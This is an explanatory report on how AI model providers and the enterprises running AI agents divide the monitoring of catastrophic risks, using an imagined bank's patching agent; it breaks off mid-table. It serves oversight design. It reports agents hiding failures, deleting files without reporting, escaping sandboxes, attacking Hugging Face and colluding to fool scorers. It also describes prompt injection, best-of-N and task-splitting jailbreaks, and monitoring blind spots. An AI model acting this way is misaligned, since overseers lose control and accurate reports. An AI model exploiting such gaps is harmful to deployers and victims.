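# How AI model providers and the enterprises that run AI agents share the monitoring of catastrophic risks

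## Who are the parties, and what are they watching for?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and look after servers. Most rent the model from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead of building it themselves. The model runs on the developer's computers or a cloud company's, while the agent's actions take effect in the customer's systems. So when an agent does something dangerous, the evidence is in at least two places, and the firms that hold it have different duties and reasons to look. Who should watch for what depends partly on engineering and partly on contracts and law, and in 2026 providers and their customers began to dispute it openly.

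The problem of sharing the monitoring arises only with hosted models. If a company downloads a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public and runs it on its own machines, the developer sees none of the traffic and can't help monitor it.

### Four parties and a bank

An imaginary bank has a few thousand servers and has to install a fix, or patch, for each flaw that researchers find in their software. It buys a product that uses an agent to do this. The bank is the deployer, which runs the agent, gives it tools and permissions, and uses the results. The firm that built the product is the application vendor. The product needs a model, which the bank rents through a cloud host, a company that serves other firms' models, as Amazon does through Bedrock. The provider is the firm that developed the model and sets the terms of its use.

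Not every deal involves all four parties. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest models, through Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, and also through its own API, the interface a customer's software uses to send requests to the model. A bank that buys directly from OpenAI has no separate cloud host, and a bank whose engineers write the agent themselves has no application vendor. Having fewer parties simplifies the contracts, but it also removes a company that might have noticed a problem.

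The provider cannot foresee everything its customers will do with the model. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that what such a system can do depends on the prompts, tools and other systems around it, which the bank and its vendor choose in this case. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems.

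### How the agent works

Suppose the bank tells its agent to fix a flaw in the web-server software on 40 machines. The agent's software sends the model a prompt containing the task, standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as running a command or opening a support ticket. The model returns text, which may include a tool call. A tool call is a structured request for software outside the model to do something, such as run a command that shows which version machine 12 has installed.

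The model cannot run the command itself. Software on the bank's side reads the tool call, checks it against the agent's permissions and executes it, using an account on a real machine. It then adds the output to the conversation and sends the model a new request. The model's next tool call might download the patch, and the one after that might install it. The loop ends when the model answers without a tool call, the software reaches a limit on time or money, or somebody at the bank stops it.

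A long job can repeat this loop hundreds of times, and each pass is a separate request to the model. Many of the individual commands could be part of either legitimate work or an attack. For example, an agent assigned to patch software would naturally start by searching the network for machines with an outdated web server, and an attacker might well do the same.

### What counts as catastrophic

Most of what can go wrong here is ordinary. If a bad patch takes the bank's website down for an afternoon, the IT department handles it. Providers reserve their catastrophic-risk frameworks for much larger harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version), which governs how the company tests and releases potentially dangerous models, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

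The framework's thresholds are based on what a model can do, so that a dangerous model can be identified before it causes harm. The highest threshold for cyberattacks is "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches it if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them (zero-day exploits), with no human involved. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when a person has given it only a broad goal.

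Lists of catastrophic risks differ. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, lists four areas: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It puts security among the "general" risks, whereas OpenAI has a Critical threshold for cyber capability. For a bank with an agent on its servers, cyberattack and loss of control matter most. Chemical risk has some relevance too, since anyone who can reach the model behind the patching agent could try asking it about nerve gas.

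### Misuse

Misuse is a person using the model to cause harm. At the bank, an employee or an intruder with a stolen login might tell the patching agent to break into another company. Prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a log file, is also misuse, because a person is still using the model to cause harm even though the bank's staff are innocent.

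On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published rather alarming evidence of how much such a person could get out of a current model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated company network built for practising attacks. AISI had left a weak path for the models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in this one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

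GPT-6.2 Astra broke the network in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

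AISI told the models to break in and they did, so the test measures what a malicious person could get them to do. It does not show that models would attack anyone unprompted. The conditions also favored the attacker. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that AISI had disabled the safeguards against cyber misuse that public users would meet. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real bank has a security team that might notice an intrusion within 15 hours. AISI also gave the models more access at the start than it intended.

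Still, the safeguards do not stop every attempt at misuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts crafted to get round a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra therefore still fails to refuse about one request in twelve. At these prices, the cost of running the model does not deter misuse, so preventing it depends heavily on somebody noticing the attempts that get through.

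### Autonomous misbehaviour

Autonomous misbehaviour is an agent taking harmful actions that nobody asked for or authorised. For example, the bank might give an agent an innocent instruction to update every server. The agent might then find an administrator's password in a configuration file and use it on a machine outside its remit. Or it might fail to install a patch and edit the compliance report so that the server looks patched.

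Gray Swan's tracker, launched in the same week as AISI's report, measures something close to this with a benchmark for reward hacking, where an agent uses a shortcut to satisfy a task's scoring without doing the task properly. Gray Swan gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent told to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

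| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain. Faisal notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom is too large for any plausible error to explain, and a deployer that picks its model on price alone could choose one near the bottom. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

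A test of cheating has to offer some way to cheat, and plenty of real jobs don't, so the percentages don't give the rates for a real bank. If they did, 1,000 patching jobs would include about 8 with some cheating on GPT-6.2 Astra and more than 600 on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Deleting a colleague's file is also far from catastrophic, but the same behaviour can occur on a larger scale. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer, a form of reward hacking. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs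 of deception during safety tests* reported another incident, in which agents running on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation.

Newer models have not settled the matter. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as careful and respectful of the limits of its task. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, sets that description against independent tests in which the model overstepped those limits. (A supply chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.)

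Most of the misbehaviour that users report looks milder. Reward Hacking in the Wild, the project behind *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has published 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, gathered from public posts. About 17% involve destructive actions and 7% unauthorised access. Nearly four in five describe no real damage or a recoverable loss, while 121 reports, or 3.4%, describe irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model classified them. They include only what users noticed and chose to post, so they don't show how often agents misbehave, and they would miss any misbehaviour that an agent hid from its user.

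Recognising misuse and autonomous misbehaviour requires different evidence. Misuse is easier to recognise when the monitor knows who is asking and what else that person has asked for. Recognising autonomous misbehaviour requires comparing what the agent did with what it had permission to do, and at the bank that comparison may depend on a change-management ticket the provider has never seen.

### Five steps of monitoring

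"Monitoring" is a loose word for several jobs, and a company can do some of them without the others. It helps to separate five.

1. Record: keep telemetry, the records a system produces about its own activity, such as prompts, tool calls, network connections and logins.
2. Detect: pick out the suspicious part. An automated check might flag that the patching agent has logged in to a payments server.
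3. Investigate: establish what happened and why. Perhaps an engineer added the payments server to the job that morning and there is nothing wrong.
4. Stop: block a request, withdraw the agent's password, or close the customer's account.
5. Report: tell whoever needs to know, which may be the other parties, a regulator or the victim.

None of this is peculiar to AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk management standards include recording and reporting, and monitoring and review, as activities that run through the whole process. (They then leave both out of their own survey, to keep its scope manageable.)

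Detection can happen in real time or afterward. A real-time classifier is an automated check that scores each request or response as it passes and can block it. On its side, the bank can have its software refuse a tool call or hold it until an engineer approves it. Real-time checks can prevent harm, but they have to decide quickly, often with little context, and every false alarm delays a legitimate patch.

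After-the-fact checks work on stored records, minutes or weeks later. An analyst or a program can then compare many requests and see how things turned out. These checks cannot undo the damage. Because they need records, they are also strongly affected by zero data retention, an agreement that the provider will not store prompts and responses after processing them, with stated exceptions. AISI's runs give a sense of the time available. A nightly log review could easily come too late for an attack that takes 5 hours and 18 minutes, but it might be in time for one that takes 15 hours if someone acts on the result at once.

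OpenAI says that it has improved how its safeguards handle context from across conversations, and that GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk. An account's past activity can therefore change what the model will do for it later. In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI also lists monitoring of full trajectories, meaning an agent's entire run, including the model's written reasoning. It mentions this monitoring alongside a test that comes before internal use, so the monitoring may apply to OpenAI's own agents and not to a customer's.

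### The idea borrowed from the cloud

The cloud industry's "shared responsibility model" is an obvious precedent for dividing these jobs in the AI industry. In Amazon's version, Amazon is responsible for security *of* the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides one physical machine among many customers. The customer is responsible for security *in* the cloud, which covers its data, its users' access and its own settings. The division depends on what the customer rents. If the bank rents a bare virtual machine, it has to patch the operating system itself. If it rents a managed database, the cloud company does the patching, but the bank still decides who may read the tables. Leaving aside how well the scheme fits AI, it would make the provider responsible for the AI model and its built-in safeguards, the cloud host for the machines that serve the model,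 and the deployer for the agent's permissions, data and instructions. The application vendor's share would depend on how much of the agent it runs on the bank's behalf.

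## What does each party see of an agent's work?

Dividing the monitoring between the bank and its suppliers works only if each company has records of the events it is responsible for. Following a single job from start to finish shows which records each company has.

### One patch, eight events

In the simplest arrangement, the bank's own engineers wrote the patching agent, and it sends its requests straight to the provider's API. Its job is again to fix the web-server flaw on 40 machines, and it starts with machine 12.

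1. Instruction: the agent's software sends the model the task, the standing instructions and the list of tools. The provider receives all of this text. It doesn't receive the ticket in which a manager approved the work, unless somebody pasted the ticket into the prompt.
2. Model reasoning: before it answers, the model writes out intermediate steps, for example that machine 12 runs an old version and needs a backup first. It does this on the provider's computers. Providers commonly pass on a summary of this text, or none of it.
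3. Tool call: the model requests an install command on machine 12. Both companies have the exact wording.
4. Command execution: the bank's software runs the command under a service account, which is a login for a program instead of a person. Machine 12 can log the installer and every program the installer starts. None of this goes to the provider.
5. Network connection: the installer downloads the patch. Suppose it also contacts a second address that nobody at the bank recognises. The bank's firewall logs both connections. The provider sees neither, because the model only asked for an installation.
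6. Result returned: the bank's software sends the installer's output back to the model, a few lines ending in a message of success. Both companies have those lines, and the second address isn't in them.
7. Sub-agent started: the agent starts a second agent to work through the other 39 machines. The bank's software launches it, so the bank can tell which job it belongs to. The provider receives a new series of requests, with perhaps nothing in them to link them to the first series.
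8. Change in production: machine 12 restarts its web server, and the bank's customers begin using the new version. The bank's monitoring picks this up. The provider finds out only if the agent checks the server afterwards and sends the model what it found.

| Event | Provider | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The text, without the approval behind it | The text, the ticket and the approval |
| Model reasoning | Full text | A summary or nothing |
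| Tool call | Yes | Yes |
| Command execution | No | Yes |
| Network connection | No | Yes |
| Result returned | Whatever text the bank's software sends | That text and the original output |
| Sub-agent started | New requests, perhaps unlinked | Yes |
| Change in production | Only if the agent sends the model a report | Yes |

Each company has these records only if it chose to keep them. A bank that has never turned on process logging has no record of the command running, and a provider under a zero-data-retention agreement may have kept none of the text.

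### The provider's side

The provider can see the agent's conversation in detail. A model has no memory between requests, so the agent's software normally resends the conversation each time. By the fiftieth step of a job, a request can contain the results of the previous 49. Those results include directory listings, configuration files, error messages and occasionally passwords. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, a documentation page for its business customers, warns that credentials and personal data are not masked in the transcripts Anthropic keeps. A provider could use the contents of these requests to assemble a reasonably good map of the bank's network without access to its servers.

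The provider also has the account records, which show who pays, which API key (the secret code that identifies a customer's software) sent each request, at what hour and how often. It has the scores from its own real-time classifiers and the model's full reasoning. That reasoning may reveal whether an agent that skipped a machine had misread the list or had decided to hide a failure, though a model's written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of why it acted. The provider also serves thousands of other customers. If the same odd instruction turns up in log files at five companies in one afternoon, only a company that handles traffic for all five can notice the pattern.

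The provider has no direct knowledge of what happened on the bank's machines. The same limit applies even to Anthropic's own applications. When somebody uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a laptop, Anthropic records the conversation as it reaches the company's servers and installs nothing on the device. Anthropic says the transcript shows what people asked for and what Claude returned, "not what occurred on the device". If a program on the laptop deletes a file and nothing about the deletion goes back to the model, the transcript does not record it.

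A tool result is therefore a report from the customer's software of what happened. The software may have trimmed the output, or an intruder on machine 12 may have forged it. The customer's software also resends the earlier conversation to the provider and could have altered it. If the software supplies an earlier reply that Anthropic can't match to one it captured, Anthropic's session transcript marks the reply as "client-asserted", meaning that Anthropic hasn't verified who wrote it. The transcript also marks where the software condensed or rewrote the history partway through a job, sometimes only because the conversation had grown too long.

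The provider also knows little about the people behind the work. An API key identifies the bank's account and perhaps one project, but it doesn't show whether an engineer, a scheduled job or a thief who copied the key started the work. Anthropic can see more when employees sign in to its own products. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* lists a verified user ID and email address among the details attached to each session. Even then, Anthropic couldn't tell from an email address whether the engineer had permission to patch the payments servers on a Friday night.

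For the same reason, the provider can't see the purpose of an agent's work. Only the ticket distinguishes the patching agent's search for outdated servers from an attacker's, and a forged ticket pasted into the prompt would look much the same to the provider as a real one.

Finally, each provider sees only its own model's part of the work. The bank might have one company's model plan the work and a cheaper model from another company write the commands. The first provider would see a sensible plan and the second would see the commands, but neither would see both. If the sub-agent that handles the other 39 machines runs on another company's model, the first provider sees only the call that started it and any summary it returned.

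### The deployer's side

The bank has three kinds of log that the provider never receives. Process logs list the programs that ran on each machine and which program started each one. Network logs list the connections. Identity logs list the accounts that logged in and the permissions they used. The bank also has the ticket, the list of approved machines and the name of whoever pressed the button.

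In the patching job, the firewall log records the connection to the unexplained address, and the process log ties it to the installer. Suppose the identity log also records the agent's service account logging in to a payments server ten minutes later, while the ticket lists 40 web servers and no payments server. Combining these records would give an analyst good reason to stop the job, based almost entirely on information the provider doesn't have.

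How well this works depends on how the bank assigns accounts. If five agents and two engineers share one service account, the identity log contains a single name for all seven. Separate identities for individual agents would remedy this, and KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), previewed them at its December conference.

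Better record-keeping won't show the bank everything. The bank can see that the agent edited a compliance report, but without the model's full reasoning it may not learn whether the model intended to deceive anyone. When the provider's classifier fires, the bank sees a refusal or a block, but not that twenty earlier requests scored just under the threshold, which might have been a better warning. The bank also doesn't know what is happening at other companies. Its analyst may mistake an instruction hidden in a log file for garbled text when the provider has already seen the same instruction hijack agents elsewhere.

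### How the route changes the picture

All of that assumed the bank connects directly to the provider. Most other ways to rent a model move some of the records to a different company, and one can leave the provider unable to see any of the conversation.

| Route | Who runs the loop | Who runs the commands | Provider's view | Bank's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | Bank | Bank | Conversation and full reasoning | Conversation and execution |
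| Cloud host (Bedrock) | Bank | Bank | No customer content | Conversation and execution |
| Application vendor, direct API | Vendor | Vendor's software, often on the bank's machines | Conversation, under the vendor's account | Effects in its own systems, plus what the vendor shares |
| Provider-hosted agent | Provider | Provider | Conversation, and execution in its own sandbox | Effects in its own systems, plus what the provider shares |
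| Provider-hosted agent, customer-run sandbox | Provider | Bank | Conversation, without direct sight of execution | Execution, plus what the provider shares |

#### Cloud hosts

On Bedrock, Amazon copies each provider's software into accounts that Amazon operates, one per provider in each region. An answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, quotes the company's documentation as saying that providers cannot access those accounts and therefore cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and completions. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) repeated this on 2 December, while announcing that customers could now run Claude models on Amazon-managed equipment in their own data centres.

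Anthropic's strongest models were briefly an exception. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that anyone using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock had to choose a setting that sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people could review them. AWS now labels that setting "legacy" and says it keeps content within AWS and doesn't support review by the provider. AWS's *Data retention* describes a replacement mode in which Amazon does the human review itself for models whose provider requires it.

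Amazon, rather than the model provider, may still be checking the traffic. How much it stores depends on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon stores traffic flagged by its classifiers for most OpenAI models, and all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for later automated checks. A bank could easily miss this, because AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states flatly that Bedrock doesn't store inputs and outputs, which seems to conflict with those exceptions. The entry for the particular model is the safer guide.

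The comparison across customers moves to Amazon too, and it shrinks on the way. Amazon can compare Bedrock customers with one another. It can't compare them with the people who use the same model directly from the provider, and it didn't build the model whose behaviour it is judging. (Other cloud hosts may set different terms.)

#### Application vendors

When the bank buys a finished product, the vendor's software usually holds the record of the conversation. The vendor therefore has the prompts, tool calls and results that the bank would have had if its own engineers had written the agent. The bank still has process, network and identity logs of what the product does on the bank's machines, but it may have to ask the vendor why the product took a particular action.

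The provider's customer is the vendor. If the vendor sends every client's traffic with one API key, the provider sees a single account in which the bank's patching job is mixed with those of forty other firms. The vendor can label the traffic by client if the provider's API has a field for it. Without labels, one compromised client is hard to identify, and closing the account would cut off the other forty.

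The bank in the original example bought its agent from a vendor, and the agent uses a model rented through Bedrock. This combination is the worst for visibility. The model provider sees no content, the bank sees the agent's effects but not the conversation, and Amazon sees the vendor's account. Only the vendor, quite possibly the smallest of the four companies, is sure to have the whole conversation available for a person to read.

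#### Agents that the provider runs

Providers also offer to run the loop themselves. In Anthropic's version, Claude Managed Agents, the customer sets a task, and Anthropic's systems keep the conversation going and recover from errors. If the tools also run in a sandbox (an isolated environment for the agent's commands) hosted by Anthropic, Anthropic can see the commands execute and the connections they open. But a patching agent eventually has to reach the bank's servers, and what it does on machine 12 still appears only in the bank's logs. Amazon's December announcement included a preview of Claude Managed Agents for Bedrock. AWS operates that service, so Amazon runs the loop there instead of Anthropic.

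A customer can instead run an agent's tool calls on its own infrastructure, as Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes. The customer runs a small program there, called a worker, which picks up each session that Anthropic places in a queue. The model still runs on Anthropic's side. When it requests a tool call, the worker carries out the call locally and sends back the result.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* presents the benefit as keeping sensitive files, packages and services inside the customer's perimeter, under the customer's own network policies and audit logging. That's accurate, but tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic, since the model couldn't continue without them. If the agent opens a file of customer records on the bank's server, the file stays there, but Anthropic receives the text that the agent read from it. The bank's real gain is having its own process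 and network logs for every command. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's agent software can also execute tools locally but doesn't separate the agent loop from the execution in this way.

### The Compliance API

Deployers can buy or switch on several tools that fill some of these gaps. Most of these tools record the conversation. A bank that wrote its own agent already has that record, so the tools help most when someone else's software runs the agent.

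Anthropic's Compliance API lets a customer's security team download records that Anthropic holds, and it has two parts. The first, the Activity Feed, lists who did what and when, including logins, file uploads, new API keys and changed settings. It contains no prompts or responses. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* says that, with one narrow exception, recording begins only when the customer first enables the API. A bank that first enables it after an incident will generally find no record in the feed of activity before or during the incident.

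The second part returns transcripts, which are much more detailed. They contain the user's prompts, Claude's replies, and its tool calls and their results. By default Anthropic cuts each tool input and each piece of result text at 10,000 bytes, but it returns up to about a megabyte on request. The transcripts leave out the model's reasoning, the application's standing instructions to the model, the tool definitions, and all images. The documented fields include no classifier score. If a message is marked "not captured", the customer can't tell whether Anthropic has no record of it or is withholding the record under its data-handling policies.

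The larger limitation is that the transcripts cover only employees signed in to the applications of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's subscription for large organisations. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* states that they exclude prompts and responses from software that uses an API key, Claude Code sessions that run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, and sessions under zero data retention.

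The security team's view of an agent's work can therefore depend on how an engineer logged in. If the engineer patches machine 12 in Claude Code with the bank's Enterprise account, the team can download the transcript afterwards, but if Claude Code runs the same commands with an API key, the team gets only administrative events. The same limit applies to the patching agent that the bank built on the API. The bank can fill this gap by logging its own agent's requests, but it has to build the logging before it needs the records.

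### Inference hooks and other checks on the loop

The Compliance API lets the customer review past activity. Inference hooks, which Anthropic launched on 5 August 2026, let the customer block a request before the model receives it. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks*, when an employee submits a prompt, Anthropic pauses the request and sends the conversation to a server run by the customer or its security supplier. By default, that server has five seconds to answer "allow" or "deny".

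*Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks* (Levi, 2026), a review for the security vendor Mint, notes that the check happens once per request to the model, so it runs again every time a tool returns a result. If a web page contains hidden instructions, the customer's server can inspect the page's text before the model reads it. A filter that checked only what the employee typed would miss the attack.

Levi also complained in August that customers could check only what went into the model. Anthropic has since closed part of that gap. If a customer turns on the "Validate tool calls" setting, Anthropic also sends the customer's server the tool calls in a reply and waits for a verdict before any of them runs. One verdict covers all the calls in the reply, so ten commands pass or fail together. The server can't edit a request or veto the text of a reply.

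The hooks leave out much the same things as the transcripts. Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration* lists standing instructions, tool definitions, hidden reasoning and raw files as excluded. The server that inspects the content receives only text, so a screenshot of a customer database would pass through uninspected. Some features that Anthropic runs for the customer, such as security scans and code reviews, make model calls that bypass the hook. The customer sees the results of those calls but not their transcripts.

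An important setting determines whether Anthropic blocks a request or lets it through unchecked when the customer's server is down or slow. In August, Levi found that the default was to let it through. Levi gives the example of nginx, a popular web server that rejects anything over 1 megabyte unless someone changes its configuration. Anthropic may send transcripts of up to 10 megabytes, and it counts a rejection as a failure. Under the default setting, the longest conversations, with the largest attachments, would therefore go unchecked.

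Like the transcripts, inference hooks don't cover software that uses the API, or Claude on Bedrock or Google Cloud. For an agent that the bank builds itself, the nearest substitute is a check in the agent's own code. Anthropic's kit for building agents lets a customer's check run before each tool call and block or modify the call. In the documentation's example, the check stops Claude from creating a type of file that programs use to store secrets. Such checks give the bank finer control than a server that can only allow or deny, but they work only if the bank's engineers write them and nobody removes them.

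### Gateways

A gateway is a server that sits between agents and the things they call. If the bank routes all its agents' traffic through one, it can log and refuse calls in one place, whichever company's model each agent uses. This partly solves the problem that when a job is split between two providers, neither sees the whole job.

Amazon's gateway is part of Bedrock AgentCore, the company's service for running agents. AgentCore's policy feature decides which actions an agent may take. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (AWS, 2026) describes a June 2026 update that also lets the gateway inspect, in real time, the input to each call to a tool, another agent or a model, and the output of each authorised action. It checks for prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data, among other things. Google has a similar product, the Agent Gateway, which *Deploying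 agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) presents as part of a common set of security controls for agents.

A gateway can only log what passes through it. If the patching agent has a tool that runs commands on machine 12, the gateway can record the install command and its output. It does not record the second program that the installer started, or the connection to the strange address, unless that traffic also has to go through the gateway. An agent that finds a password and logs in to another machine directly also bypasses the gateway. The bank's process and network logs are still the only evidence of those events.

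### Session-aware guardrails

Amazon also sells its checks separately, for customers to call from their own agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) announced this option in June. At any step of the loop, the agent's software can send text to Amazon and get back numerical scores for severity and confidence. The customer's application, not Amazon, then has to decide whether to block, redact or warn, as AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains.

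This gives the bank a number it can record even when nothing crosses the threshold. Its model provider never gives it one. However, the scores come from Amazon's checks and may not agree with the provider's own.

On 29 November 2026 Amazon announced a version of its Bedrock guardrails that takes the earlier conversation into account. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026) summarises its two checks. One looks for prompt attacks spread over several turns or hidden in tool results. It should also raise fewer false alarms over harmless instructions, such as telling a coding agent to ignore certain files. The other examines prompts and tool calls for security threats, such as commands that could expose passwords or raise an account's privileges, and flags connections to addresses that Amazon's threat intelligence lists as malicious.

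That last feature could matter quite a lot for the patching agent, because it brings in knowledge from outside the bank. If the agent proposed to download a file from an address on Amazon's list, the application could stop the call, ask an engineer to confirm it or log it. The feature wouldn't have caught the installer in the traced job, because the installer's second connection never appeared in a tool call.

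The check also depends on the bank's software, which supplies the standing instructions and earlier turns. Amazon then selects the parts it considers relevant. If the software leaves out a tool result, the check runs without it. It's too early to count on the check, because Amazon has published no figures for detection or false alarms. For now, Amazon offers the feature only to customers on an approved list, and only in two American regions.

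### OpenTelemetry

These tools all produce records in different formats. OpenTelemetry is an open standard that many companies already use to collect telemetry from ordinary software. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to details such as the model, the number of tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) and the tool that an agent called. If three suppliers used these names, a bank running agents from all of them could search all the logs with one query. The conventions standardize the format of the records, but each supplier still decides how much to include.

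According to Anthropic's documentation, the OpenTelemetry logs for Claude Code and Cowork, its agent for office work, go to storage that the customer runs as the work happens, while Anthropic holds the Compliance API transcripts and provides them on request. Unlike the transcripts, the logs include token use, cost and details of the device, such as the folder in which the agent was working. But they record less of the content. Prompts and replies appear only if the customer's settings allow it, tool inputs appear as shortened summaries, and a tool result may be reduced to its size and whether the call succeeded. For the install on machine 12, the log might record only that a command returned 2,000 bytes and succeeded.

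Anthropic recommends the transcripts for content, and the two sets of records share user and organisation identifiers, so a customer can match them up. Security companies have begun to sell products that combine Claude conversations with logs from the customer's devices. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* includes such products from eSentire and Evoke Security among many others, and eSentire's also adds identity and cloud logs. For an agent built on the API, the bank's engineers would have to link these records themselves. They could give every job a number and have the agent's software attach it to each model request, command and sub-agent. An analyst who noticed the strange connection from machine 12 could then trace it back through the installer to the tool call and the ticket.

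## Why is checking each request on its own not enough?

When the danger is in the text of a single request, a provider can check each request as it arrives, block it if it looks dangerous, and then delete it. If someone asks the bank's patching agent how to make nerve gas, a real-time classifier can detect the danger from that sentence alone. Cross-request monitoring, the automated analysis of many requests together, over time and across accounts, is meant to detect harm that no single request reveals.

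### Harm that shows only in aggregate

The simplest example is repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which someone repeatedly makes small changes to a prompt, perhaps hundreds of times, until a version gets through. If a safeguard stops 99% of the variations and each try is independent, 300 tries have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The safeguard misclassifies that variation as harmless, but the account also has a long run of earlier blocked requests, which a provider can count without keeping their text.

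Counting refusals doesn't help when the model has no reason to refuse. A person can divide a harmful project into tasks that each look like ordinary work, give them to the model in separate conversations, and combine the results elsewhere. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tried this in 1,080 runs with nine models and two harmful projects. They counted a run as a success if it produced at least half of the components on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7% when one prompt contained the whole project, 26% when the tasks were spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each task had its own conversation. For two of the nine models, dividing the project made no meaningful difference.

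An hour of a long hacking campaign may look like an hour of a security engineer's normal work. The difference can become clear over several weeks, because an intruder may examine the networks of thirty unrelated companies, while a bank's engineers examine the bank's own network.

Checking each request on its own can also miss the use of stolen credentials. If a thief copies the bank's API key, the provider attributes the thief's requests to the bank. A request to list the servers on a network looks normal because the bank's account sends such requests every day. The provider may be able to detect the theft only by comparing the requests with the account's history, for example by noticing unfamiliar machine names or activity at unusual hours. That history can also mislead the provider, because the bank's good record makes the thief look trustworthy. The bank can identify the theft more reliably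 because it can check whether its own software sent the requests.

An agent can also drift from its instructions over a long job. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of a system that keeps acting after being told to stop. Each later action might be fine if nobody had given that order. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes earlier trouble during limited internal use of a model trained for long jobs. The company saw failures that its tests had missed and paused access. In one case, the model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could submit code to a public repository. OpenAI concluded that monitoring individual actions was no longer enough for agents that run for hours, days or weeks, and it added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access.

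Drift is a special case, though, because a provider may be able to detect it without storing anything. Each request normally includes the earlier conversation, so a classifier that reads the full text of the 200th request in a job may have both the order to stop and everything the agent did afterwards. This advantage disappears if the software condenses the conversation, if a sub-agent starts a new one, or if a person deliberately spreads the work over separate sessions.

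### The arithmetic of weak evidence

Suppose that one account in a million is harmful, and that a monitor can recognise a mildly suspicious feature of a request, such as an interest in which machines run outdated software. The feature appears in 33% of requests from harmful accounts and 20% of requests from innocent ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing the feature in a request multiplies the odds that the account is harmful by 33/20, or 1.65.

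The odds start at about 1 to a million, so one such request raises them to 1.65 to a million, which is still too low for any sensible company to act on. But if the account sends *n* such requests, and each is independent evidence, the odds become 1.65^n to a million.

| Suspicious requests so far | Odds if the monitor keeps count | Probability that the account is harmful | Odds if the provider deletes everything each time |
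|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 to a million | 0.0002% | 1.65 to a million |
| 10 | 150 to a million | 0.015% | 1.65 to a million |
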